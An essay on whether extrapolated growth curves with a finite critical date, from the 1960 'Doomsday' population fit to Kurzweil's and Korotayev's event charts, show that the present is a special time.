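# Is the moment before a predicted break in the trend special? The logic of "now is a special time" in forecasts

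## What the claim says and what it assumes

In *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a growth curve to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The choice of day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026), but the fit was serious. That day has passed, and the world has a little over 8 billion people.

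Some growth curves, extended forward, reach infinity at a definite date, called the critical date and written t_c. When that date is close, and especially when several trends give roughly the same one, people tend to conclude that they live in a special time, just before a great change. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, reasoned this way from world population, world economic output and a set of stock market indices. They found all of these compatible with a single critical date, 2052 give or take ten years, and took it to mark an abrupt transition to a new regime. In his 2019 essay *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that economists in ancient Egypt, Rome and Stalin's Russia, given modern methods, would all have extended past economic growth to a critical date in the early 21st century.

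### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. Bacteria with unlimited food and room grow this way: the colony takes the same few hours to double, whatever its size. It eventually passes any given size but is finite at every date, so an exponential curve has no critical date.

Logistic growth starts out nearly exponential, but its percentage rate falls as the quantity grows, and the curve levels off at a ceiling. Fruit flies in a milk bottle roughly follow this pattern, because more flies means more competition for the same food.

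In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity itself, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. This requires some kind of positive feedback. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people, unlike flies, can communicate and join forces, so a larger population copes better with its surroundings. Because the growth rate doubles when the population does, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 50 years, the next takes 25 and the one after that 12.5, and the total stays under 100 years no matter how many doublings follow.

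The equations differ by less than one might expect. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, starts from the exponential rule, in which the yearly increase is proportional to the population N. Subtract a term proportional to N² and the result is logistic growth. Add the term instead and the population runs away, and once the added term dominates, the solution is

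N = C / (t_c − t)

where C is a constant and t_c − t is the time remaining, the years from a given moment to the critical date. Each time the time remaining halves, N doubles.

The table below shows three quantities that all start at 1 and grow at first by 1 percent a year. The hyperbolic one is 100 / (100 − t), and the logistic one has a ceiling of 4.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
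|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 2.12 | 1.90 | 4.00 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 2.10 | 10.00 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 2.22 | 100.00 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 2.23 | no value |
| 200 | 7.39 | 3.31 | −1.00 |

The hyperbolic and exponential columns are nearly the same for the first 25 years but clearly different by year 90. At year 25, the hyperbolic column is about 4 percent above the exponential one, which is less than the typical 7 percent scatter of the historical population estimates around the 1960 curve.

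On a graph, the hyperbolic curve gets ever closer to a vertical line at year 100 but never touches it. This line is called a vertical asymptote, and it means that the quantity grows past every bound before a finite date. A curve can look steep without having one. An exponential curve also looks almost vertical if the graph covers enough doublings, but the steep part moves to the right whenever someone extends the graph.

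### What can happen at the critical date

The formula breaks down in the last two rows of the table. At year 100 it divides by zero, and afterwards it returns negative numbers, which mean nothing for a population. No physical quantity becomes infinite. Johansen and Sornette make this point about population on a finite Earth, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) adds that the 1960 paper never implied otherwise. So the formula must fail by the critical date, and it may well fail earlier.

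*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) shows one way this happens. It derives the hyperbola from a more general growth equation, using an approximation that is accurate only while the population, in suitable units, is small. Near the critical date the population is large, so the approximation fails before the formula reaches infinity. Without the approximation, the general equation gives even faster growth, and whatever stops a real population from growing has to come from outside the equation.

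The hyperbola also contains no information about what comes next, because the same hyperbolic past is compatible with different futures. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a population peak of 8.23 billion around 2030. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) cites a best current estimate of 10.3 billion, towards the end of the century.

### The argument step by step

With the curves in hand, the reasoning from a growth trend to a special present has five steps.

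1. A measured trend follows a curve that has a critical date.
2. That date is near.
3. Other trends give about the same date.
4. So the present is the moment before a break.
5. So the present is special.

If the record is short or noisy, the argument can fail at its first step, because an exponential or logistic curve may fit the data as well as a hyperbola does. The trend may also have followed a hyperbola once and since left it, as world population seems to have done. In Hart's figures, the population took more than 300 years to double to 1 billion in 1805, 121 years to double to 2 billion, and 48 years to double to 4 billion in 1974. On a hyperbola, the next doubling should have been much quicker, but it also took 48 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that if the 1960 formula had held, the population would have been doubling every six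 months by the end of 2025.

Whether the date is near depends on how precisely the data fix it. For world population alone, the 1960 fit gave 2026, Yakovenko's gives 2030, and the simplest fit by Johansen and Sornette that left the date free gave 2078. Depending on the fit, we are either at the critical date or about half a century before it. The date can also look near because of how a graph is drawn. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly remarks that a chart of accelerating innovation that appears to put the great change now would have put it in 1800 if it had been drawn in 1800.

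Alexander's Egyptian and Roman economists are meant to answer this worry, since a predicted date that stays the same for millennia does not depend on when the forecast is made. But the historical record may not support such a stable date. In Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall describes an observer in 200 BCE who extends the Neolithic trend and expects the population to reach today's size by the year 1000. Birchenall is discussing population and Alexander economic output, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, it is hard to maintain that observers in every age would have predicted the right century whatever they measured.

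Agreement between trends adds little evidence if the trends have a common cause. More people produce more goods, and growing output lifts share prices. Johansen and Sornette attribute the date shared by their three trends to the interplay of population, capital and technology, so the trends are probably not independent confirmations of it. An analyst can also build the agreement into the fit. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay from early 2026, fits hyperbolas with a single shared critical date to five measures connected with AI. When the measures are fitted separately, only a count of research papers about "emergent" behavior yields a date. Straight lines fit the other four better than hyperbolas do.

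Even a sound curve with a near date does not guarantee a break ahead. A break here means a critical transition, in which the system passes a threshold and changes from one regime to another. A quantity can instead leave its hyperbola early and gently. Johansen and Sornette put the peak of the population growth rate, 2.1 percent a year, in 1970, some 80 years before their critical date. They interpret this as the rounding-off of a sharp corner and suggest that humanity may already have entered the transition. If so, people today are in the middle of the change rather than just before it. People can also misjudge a turning point while living near it. *The Population Bomb*, Paul and Anne Ehrlich's book and the best-known warning of a population explosion, appeared in 1968, just as the acceleration was ending. The Ehrlichs were right that a turning point was near but mistook its direction.

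### Three meanings of "special"

Even if all of this holds and a break is close, whether the present is special depends on what "special" means. People use the word in at least three ways. A time can be special because it is close to a break, because things are changing at an unusual rate, or because it matters more than other times for what follows.

A moment can be important, have an unusual rate of change, or be close to a break in the trend without having the other two properties. Suppose a dam collapses and floods the valley below, sixty years after its builders decide how deep to lay the foundations. The builders' decision is the important moment because it settles whether the valley will one day flood, but the collapse is still sixty years off and there is no reservoir yet whose level could change. The rate of change is unusual one wet spring decades later, when the water rises faster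 than in any other season, but the dam holds, the level drops again, and nothing comes of it. Only the evening before the collapse is close to the break. The water is then as still as on a thousand other evenings, and the foundations are already gone, so nobody can prevent the flood.

If the five steps succeed, they show only that the break is close. A record rate of change is weak evidence even for that, because the growth rate on a hyperbolic curve is always at a record high, in year 10 of the table as much as in year 99. Concluding that the present is important requires a further premise about what people can still change.

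It is easy to slide from one meaning of "special" to another. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", a claim about importance, and in the next sentence that "the world has never changed as fast", a claim about speed. He links the two by saying that people will soon have much greater powers to transform their surroundings and themselves. His argument depends on that link, because speed alone would not show that our time is important.

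MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, quotes the passage and then narrows importance to what a person could act on. He calls a time influential to the extent that a unit of resources spent directly at that time can be expected to do good. In his example, a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of humanity and had no means of knowing it lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that this definition leaves important ambiguities unresolved, so even the third meaning of "special" still has more than one reading.

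### Prior and likelihood ratio

None of the steps is certain, so a forecaster has to assign them probabilities, using a prior and a likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability a forecaster gives a claim before counting the evidence under discussion. If one decade in a hundred has ended in a break of the relevant kind, 1 percent is a reasonable prior for the coming decade. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If curves that point to a critical date in the near future appear before half of all real breaks, but also in a tenth of the decades that end without one, the ratio is 5. Finding such a curve then raises the probability of a break from 1 percent to just under 5 percent.

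## How a growth curve puts a date on infinity

The argument for a special present starts from a growth curve with a critical date. Whether a curve has such a date depends on how its percentage growth rate changes as the quantity grows.

### From a growth rate to a date

In the simplest case, a population N grows at a constant rate a:

dN/dt = aN

Here dN/dt is the increase per year. The solution is N = N₀e^(at), where N₀ is the starting population and t is the number of years since the start. N is finite for every value of t, so there is no critical date.

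Now let the growth rate rise with the population, by adding a positive number d to the exponent:

dN/dt = aN^(1+d)

Dividing both sides by N gives a growth rate of aN^d, which goes up whenever N does.

The trick for solving this equation is to follow N^(−d), which is 1 divided by N^d, instead of N itself. It shrinks as the population grows, and it reaches zero only if the population becomes infinite. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

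−d · N^(−d−1) · dN/dt = −d · N^(−d−1) · aN^(1+d) = −ad

The powers of N cancel, so N^(−d) falls by the same amount every year. Anything that falls at a constant speed from a finite height reaches the ground at a definite time. Here the height is N₀^(−d) and the speed is ad, so the fall takes

1 / (a · d · N₀^d)

years. This is the time remaining at the start, and adding it to the starting year gives the critical date t_c. At every later moment N^(−d) equals ad times the time remaining. Solving for N gives

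N = K / (t_c − t)^(1/d)

with K = (ad)^(−1/d). Johansen and Sornette start from the same equation and get the same form. When d is 1, it is the simple hyperbola N = K / (t_c − t).

The current growth rate is aN^d, so the time remaining is 1 divided by (d times the current growth rate). This is finite for every positive d, however small. The table below shows this for populations that all start out growing at 2 percent a year.

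| d | First doubling (years) | Second doubling (years) | Time remaining at the start (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 29.3 | 20.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 31.2 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 34.7 | 34.7 | no critical date |

No real data set could distinguish the last two rows, although one has a critical date and the other does not. The date in the fourth row also has no practical use. With d at 0.01, the population would double a hundred times in the first 2,500 years, growing by a factor of about 10^30, and would still be only halfway to the critical date. Any real quantity would reach some limit long before then. A critical date is informative only if d is large enough for the date to arrive within a modest number of doublings.

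A curve that grows faster than an exponential has a critical date only if its doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as they do when each is a fixed fraction of the one before. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of N instead of a power of N, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. They become arbitrarily short, but their sum is infinite, so the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date.

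The date also depends on the starting value. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, von Hoerner (1975) estimated that for world population d is 1 and a is about 5 × 10⁻¹² per person per year. With these values, a population of 1 billion has 200 years left, one of 2 billion has 100, and one of 4 billion has 50. If a plague killed half of the 4 billion and changed nothing else, the critical date would come 50 years later.

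### Reading the date off a hyperbola

When d is 1, N^(−d) is 1/N, so a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line that falls to zero at the critical date. You can find the year by extending the line with a ruler.

Keay drew such a graph in *Future Of The Human Race*, a 1961 article for the New Zealand newspaper The Press, but labelled it as land per person, which is a constant divided by N. It was about 338 acres at the time of Christ and 12 acres in 1961, and the curve put it at about 5 acres by the end of the century and zero in 2026. These numbers fit a straight line quite well, with a loss of one sixth of an acre a year for two millennia. The graph also makes the absurdity easier to see, since zero acres per person is impossible. Von Hoerner plotted 1/N for the years since 1700 and found no sign of the points bending away from the line up to 1970.

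Yakovenko knew of no demography paper with this kind of graph, though physicists commonly use one to locate a phase transition. The 1960 paper instead plots the logarithm of N against the logarithm of the time remaining. This is good for finding the exponent 1/d, which is the slope of the line, but poor for finding the date, because one must choose a date to compute the time remaining.

The choice matters because a later date can partly make up for a larger exponent. When Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as critical dates for world population, the best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 model, gives 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 as another reasonable fit by eye. The inverse plot avoids this problem only by assuming that the exponent is exactly 1. If it is not, 1/N curves slightly, and a straight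 line drawn through it reaches zero in the wrong year.

Doubling times also give an estimate of the critical date. On a hyperbola with d = 1, each doubling takes half of the time remaining when it begins, so when it ends, the time remaining is as long as the doubling took. In Hart's figures, world population took 48 years to double to 4 billion in 1974, which puts the critical date in 2022. The previous doubling took 121 years and ended in 1926, which gives 2047. The 25-year gap between the two dates suggests how rough the method is.

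When d = 1, the quickest way to estimate the time remaining is to divide 1 by the current growth rate. A growth rate of 1 percent a year, for example, gives 100 years. In 1972, by von Hoerner's figures, the world had 3.73 billion people and was adding 74 million a year. That is a growth rate of 2.0 percent, which gives 50 years, or a date of 2022. Von Hoerner used the slightly lower growth rate from his long-run fit and got 54 years, or 2026.

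The rule is easy to misuse, because every growing quantity has a growth rate. Von Hoerner also lists Western energy consumption, growing at 7 percent a year, and air freight, growing at 11 percent. The rule would put their critical dates 14 and 9 years away, but von Hoerner treats both as exponential, and exponential growth has no critical date. One year's growth rate cannot show which kind of curve a quantity is on. That requires a record long enough to show whether the rate has risen along with the quantity. Von Hoerner had such a record for population. He estimated that both the population and its growth rate had risen about fortyfold in 2,000 years.

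### The 1960 model and its fit

Von Foerster and colleagues arrived at the equation through their idea that people, unlike flies, can form coalitions. In the limit, they argued, a population could become so closely linked that it acts like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays better. They therefore let the growth rate per person, which they called productivity, increase with the population:

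growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

Their 1/k is the d in the derivation above, so their formula for the population is N = K / (t_c − t)^k. They called t_c "doomsday" and the time remaining "dooms-time".

To test this they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, or about 100 generations. They dropped estimates that they suspected of merely repeating others, since a number that appears in three almanacs is still only one estimate. They also left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. Then they used least squares, which means choosing the values of t_c, K and k that make the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible. The result was

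- t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

with a typical gap between curve and estimates of about 7 percent.

The value of k is surprising because the model assumed that productivity was only a "weak function" of population. If d had been 0.1, a tenfold increase in population would have raised the growth rate by about a quarter. The fit gave a d of 1.01, so a tenfold increase in population went with a slightly more than tenfold increase in the growth rate. Smith and Moore (2004), in *World Population Growth*, a set of exercises for mathematics students, ask whether the exponent turned out to be small, as the model had assumed. The fit supports a feedback between population and growth, but a much stronger one than the argument about coalitions suggested. A good fit also cannot show that coalitions are the cause, since any mechanism that made the growth rate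 proportional to N would produce the same curve.

In 1960, the time remaining in the formula was 2026.87 − 1960 = 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.990, this is 64.1, and dividing 1.79 × 10¹¹ by 64.1 gives a population of 2.79 billion. Modern estimates for that year are about 3.0 billion, so the formula is about 8 percent too low, roughly its typical error. The growth rate on the curve is k divided by the time remaining, or 1.5 percent a year in 1960.

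The paper prints the wrong factor for the doubling time. Its general formula for the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the time remaining, and with k at 0.990 the factor is 0.503, but the paper gives 0.445. For 1960, the correct factor gives a doubling time of 34 years, and the printed one gives 30. The formula gives 0.445 for growth by a factor of 1.79 instead of 2, so perhaps the leading digits of K were mistakenly used in place of the 2. The error does not affect the critical date.

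The point 0.87 of the way through 2026 is in the middle of November. But with an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, the fit could not distinguish 13 November 2026 from some day in 2022 or 2031. That range covers only the scatter of the estimates around the curve. It does not cover the main question, which was whether the equation is right and stays right until the end.

The paper acknowledges that the equation has a limited range, at least when extended backwards. It accepts the equation's estimate of about 200,000 people a million years ago. But the equation also puts the first single human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper explains that the assumption that people communicate with each other loses its meaning that far back.

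### What the authors meant by doomsday

According to the paper's subtitle, population will approach infinity on the date in question "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The authors did not expect this to happen. The last part of the paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level by matching births to deaths. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, and the authors warned that the cut would have to be larger the longer people waited.

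Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960) described von Foerster as not really believing in an infinite population and using the equation as an attention-getting illustration of where accelerating growth leads. Smith and Moore also think the paper was tongue in cheek. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found the joke and the warning hard to separate. Von Foerster had trained as a magician before he became a scientist, and he never said in public that he was joking. His papers show that an earlier version had humanity "choke" to death on the predicted day, which the published version changed to the funnier "squeezed to death".

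The joke had a serious argument behind it, about what would stop the growth. Followers of Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population tends to outrun its food supply, expected famine to stop it. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, through several technological revolutions, and would probably do so for three more. If so, no shortage would slow growth in time, and people would have to slow it deliberately. MacEachern connects this argument with von Foerster's main field, cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On this reading, the critical date is a deadline for regulating population growth.

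### The first critics

Many readers took the date at face value and objected to it. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), letters to *Science* called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors vigorously defended the mathematics. MacEachern found that von Foerster wrote a harsh rebuttal to one letter, learned just before publication that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry.

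The most direct objection was that the population could not double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Demographers raised it at the time, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), which cites *Science*. They were correct, but the limit would have mattered only very late. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the formula gives a nine-month doubling only when a year and a half remains, in the spring of 2025.

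A limit on the number of children per couple matters much earlier. If every couple raised eight children to adulthood and generations were 28 years apart, the population would quadruple every 28 years. That is growth of about 5 percent a year, and it is hard to imagine humanity as a whole growing much faster. The 1960 curve reaches this rate around 2007, 20 years before it goes to infinity, with a population of about 9 billion. From then on, growth could at most be exponential, so the population in November 2026 would be at most about 25 billion instead of infinite.

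Keay also pointed out that the equation lets newborns contribute to growth at once, while in reality 15 to 20 years pass between a person's birth and the birth of their first child. He thought this delay would postpone the critical date slightly, but combined with any limit on the number of children per parent, it removes the date altogether. Everyone who will become a parent in the next 15 years is already alive, so the number of births in those years is finite, and so is the population at the end of them. The same is true of every 15-year period after that. The equation reaches infinity because it treats people as if they could reproduce from birth and without limit. The warning still matters, since a population of 25 billion would also have been a crisis, but nothing in particular has to happen on the critical date.

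Another obvious problem is that resources are finite. *End of the world in 2026?* identifies the lack of any resource limit as the model's main defect and prefers the logistic curve, which has a ceiling. But a ceiling is of limited help if growth continues unchecked until the population reaches it. Von Hoerner calculated that the Earth could feed 180 billion people, about 48 times the population of 1972, if farmers irrigated all of its land and planted it with wheat. On the hyperbola, a 48-fold increase takes 47/48 of the time remaining before the critical date, so the population would reach this ceiling in 2025, a year before it was due to become infinite. It would have reached a ceiling of 10 billion just 34 years after 1972. The critical date becomes irrelevant only if limits slow growth long before the population reaches them, as the logistic curve assumes and von Foerster and colleagues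 denied.

The demographer Harold Dorn thought the article needed little discussion. In a 1962 passage that The Week quotes, he wrote that it would prove unreliable in record time. He was wrong about the timing, because the formula stayed close to the actual population until about 1993.

In April 1962 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published another piece in *Science*, which Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers commonly distinguish the two. A projection calculates what follows from stated assumptions, such as constant birth rates, whether or not anyone expects them to hold. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. By its subtitle, the 1960 paper is a projection, and the ordinary day in November 2026 does not refute it, because population growth did not continue as before.

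If the date is only a projection, it gives no reason to expect a break in 2026 unless there is also reason to think growth will continue as before. The paper expresses confidence that technology would keep up for another three generations, so it is partly a forecast. Von Hoerner went further in 1975. He pointed out that physical laws that lead to an infinity usually break down shortly before reaching it, and he did not expect infinitely many people. But he did "seriously predict" a drastic change within the next few decades, which people would either bring about with great effort or undergo with deep suffering.

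## Why any point on an accelerating curve can look like the edge

Von Hoerner based his prediction on a curve fitted to a long record. More often, people feel that a break is near because of a graph whose line runs almost flat and then shoots up at the right-hand edge, where the present is. Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on The Technium, that people at almost any time in history could have drawn the same graph. He was criticizing the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicts that a profound transformation of human life, which Kurzweil calls the Singularity, will happen around 2045.

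### One exponential, drawn twice

Suppose a quantity is 1 in 1900 and doubles every ten years. In 1950, someone charts the previous 50 years, and in 2000, someone else does the same. Both scale the vertical axis so that the latest value reaches the top.

| Years before the end of the chart | Value on the 1950 chart | Value on the 2000 chart | Height on either chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 32 | 3% |
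| 40 | 2 | 64 | 6% |
| 30 | 4 | 128 | 13% |
| 20 | 8 | 256 | 25% |
| 10 | 16 | 512 | 50% |
| 0 | 32 | 1,024 | 100% |

The two charts have the same shape, and on both the quantity seems to take off just as the chart ends. The value 32 is at the top of the 1950 chart but 3 percent of the way up the 2000 chart, in a stretch that looks flat. The shape doesn't depend on when the chart is drawn, because on a curve with a constant growth rate a, a point s years before the end is always e^(−as) times as high as the last point.

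In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that its level still matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, another three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the consequences were far greater.

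This is a fair point, and Kelly's argument does not address it. A smooth exponential can lead to a critical transition if there is a threshold. But the shape of the curve does not show where that threshold is, so anyone who claims it is near needs other evidence. When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, a reader objected that phase transitions do not depend on the rate of change. Someone who appears to be Kelly agreed, and added that a phase transition could come any day.

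### Kurzweil's chart of major events

The most famous chart in Kurzweil's book, "Countdown to Singularity", plots major events from the origin of life to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points fall close to a straight line, from gaps of billions of years down to gaps of a few decades.

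Kurzweil's trend line stopped about 30 years before his book came out. Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis, extended it to the previous month in *The Singularity*, a 2005 post for Washington Monthly. On the extended line, inventions that overturn everything should have been arriving about once a week. Drum asked why, in that case, the Singularity was still 40 years away.

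The absurd result comes from the axes. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the marks run 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and zero is infinitely far to the right. A line on which gaps shrink in proportion to their distance from the present therefore reaches a gap of zero at the present, whenever that is. The gaps also have to shrink. If an event happened 50 years ago and its successor is already on the list, the gap between them is at most 50 years, and for an event five years ago it is at most five.

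Kurzweil emailed Drum that nobody can extend a line on such a chart, because a logarithmic time axis cannot go into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He also denied that his Singularity is a point of infinite growth, so 2045 is not a date at which a fitted curve becomes infinite. His reply answers Drum, but it also means the chart doesn't support 2045 or any other date. Only the claim of past acceleration remains, and that depends on who chose the events.

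### Where the events come from

One version of Kurzweil's chart uses data from the physicist Theodore Modis, who became one of his critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes taking 302 milestones from 15 timelines, only 12 of them independent, and grouping them into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the internet. One timeline came without dates, so Modis added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar was the only timeline that came with dates and covered the whole period.

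Modis then asks whether there was any acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and he thought this alone could explain why the milestones get closer together towards the present.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, came to the same doubt from his own list of historical events. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans start to leave Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture begins 128 lifetimes before, and the first commercial computers appear one lifetime before. In the full list, each interval is half as long as the previous one, so history seems to converge on 2040. Schmidhuber warns readers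 that he may be biased, because he was born in 1963 and would very much like to be alive in 2040.

He also shows how a historian in 1525 could have done the same. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, so history would converge in 1540.

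Schmidhuber suspects that people and history books give equal space to longer and longer stretches of the past as they go further back. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the period between one and two. Suppose a historian keeps one event for each halving of the distance to the present. An event x years ago is then followed by one x/2 years ago, so the gap is x/2 years and the rate is 2/x events per year. This is a hyperbola, and its critical date is the day the historian made the list. The historian would get this curve even if important events had happened at a constant rate.

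Research on individual memory gives the rule some support. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* (2017) builds on neural and psychological work to model a memory whose resolution falls in proportion to how long ago something happened. The idea that whole societies forget in the same way is a guess.

In biology, a related illusion makes evolution seem faster when it is measured over shorter periods. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise Leads to the Perceived Increase in Evolutionary Rates Over Short Time Scales*, trace this pattern to errors that do not depend on time. Dividing a noisy amount of change by the elapsed time and plotting the result against that same time gives a hyperbola. O'Meara and Beaulieu got practically the same curve when they randomized the amounts of change. The event charts have a different source of error, but they also plot a rate against a time that partly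 determines it.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) defends his method against his own earlier objection, using a new list of 14 human milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI in 2023. He argues that people do not forget the most important events, and that his fit depends mostly on the milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for much forgetting. This addresses the loss of events from the distant past but not the opposite error of treating recent events as milestones too soon. The list's 2023 entry is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", which includes Facebook's industry.

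### Korotayev's fixed date

Andrey Korotayev took the event lists more seriously than most historians do. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that Kurzweil had misidentified the curve. Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, but on two logarithmic axes an exponential is bent and a hyperbola is straight. Korotayev converted each gap into a rate, by dividing one by the number of years to the next event, and let the critical date vary until the fit was best. For the list that Kurzweil took from Modis, the result was

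rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

events per year, and the curve explains 99.9 percent of the variation.

Korotayev then repeated the analysis with a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had not known of Modis's work and shared no sources with him. The lists differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, for instance, Modis has ten events and Panov seven, with little overlap. Yet the critical date for Panov's list was 2027, and the other constants were almost the same as for Modis's list. Korotayev had doubted such lists at first, but this agreement changed his mind.

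Kelly's argument doesn't apply if the trend really is hyperbolic. His example was an imagined chart drawn in 1800. On Korotayev's curve, major events in 1800 were still about 110 years apart and the critical date was more than two centuries away, so an accurate chart drawn that year would not have converged on 1800.

But the fit does not show that the hyperbola is real, because Schmidhuber's rule predicts nearly the same equation. One event per halving gives a constant of 2 and an exponent of 1, and Korotayev found 2.054 and 1.003. Two authors who never met and read different books can't have copied each other, but they could still share a bias toward remembering the recent past in more detail.

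The rule does not predict the critical date of 2029. Modis counted his years back from 2000, so a pure memory effect should give a date of about 2000. Most of the list cannot help decide between the two dates. For an event 10,000 years ago, moving the critical date by 29 years changes the predicted rate by 0.3 percent, far less than the uncertainty about when events happened. Only the last few gaps between events matter, and they depend on what a modern author counts as a major event. The critical date also depends on the method, since Panov's own calculation from his list gave 2004.

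Modis's newer list allows a rough check. In Korotayev's equation, the time from each event to the critical date is 2.054 times the gap before the next event. The gaps after the industrial revolution, modern physics, nuclear energy and the internet give critical dates of 2030, 2009, 2041 and 2052. The equation also put the milestone after the internet in 2011 or 2012. Modis saw no obvious candidate in 2012 and eventually chose AI in 2023. Four noisy gaps are too few to be sure, but the critical date seems to be moving later as the list gets longer, as it would if the acceleration came from memory.

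Korotayev interprets the date, around 2029, as an inflection point after which the pace of change falls, rather than as an explosion. He thinks the slowdown began some decades earlier.

### A test for a date that moves

Kelly is right about exponentials, but a true hyperbola has a critical date that stays the same whenever the chart is drawn. A forecaster can test for one by estimating the critical date as the current date plus 1/(growth rate), then repeating the estimate later to see whether it has moved.

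The table below applies this to the three curves from the beginning, which all grow at first by 1 percent a year.

| Year of the estimate | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 125 | 135 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 174 | 100 |
| 75 | 175 | 218 | 100 |
| 90 | 190 | 248 | 100 |

In year 0, all three curves give the same date. Under exponential growth, the date then recedes by exactly one year per year, like the horizon in front of a ship. It recedes faster if the growth rate is falling, as on the logistic curve, and stays fixed only on the hyperbola.

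In intermediate cases, the growth rate is proportional to N^d, with d between 0 and 1, and the estimated date moves later by 1 − d years per year. If d is 0.5, the estimate recedes by half a year each year even though the curve has a fixed critical date, because the simple formula assumes that d is 1. A slowly receding date therefore does not refute the claim of a break, though the break is further off than the estimate suggests. If the date recedes by a year or more every year, the growth curve provides no evidence for a break.

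When growth is slow, a few years of measurements cannot show whether the estimated date is moving, because a small error in the growth rate shifts it by decades. At a growth rate of 0.5 percent, the date is 200 years ahead, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in either direction makes it 167 or 250.

### World population

Hart's dates for the doublings of world population allow a rough version of the test. The average growth rate over a doubling is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the time the doubling took, and the estimate starts from the middle of that period.

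| Doubling | Average growth per year | Middle of the period | Estimated critical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 billion, until 1805 | under 0.23% | before 1655 | after 2088 |
| To 2 billion, 1805–1926 | 0.57% | 1865 | 2040 |
| To 4 billion, 1926–1974 | 1.44% | 1950 | 2019 |
| To 8 billion, 1974–2022 | 1.44% | 1998 | 2067 |

Until the middle of the 20th century, the date moved earlier, which means that the growth rate was rising slightly faster than the population. Exponential growth would have made the date more than 200 years later between the first two rows and another 85 years later by the third. Kelly's argument therefore does not explain away the 1960 result, because the curve von Foerster and his colleagues were looking at did have a critical date for as long as the population stayed on it.

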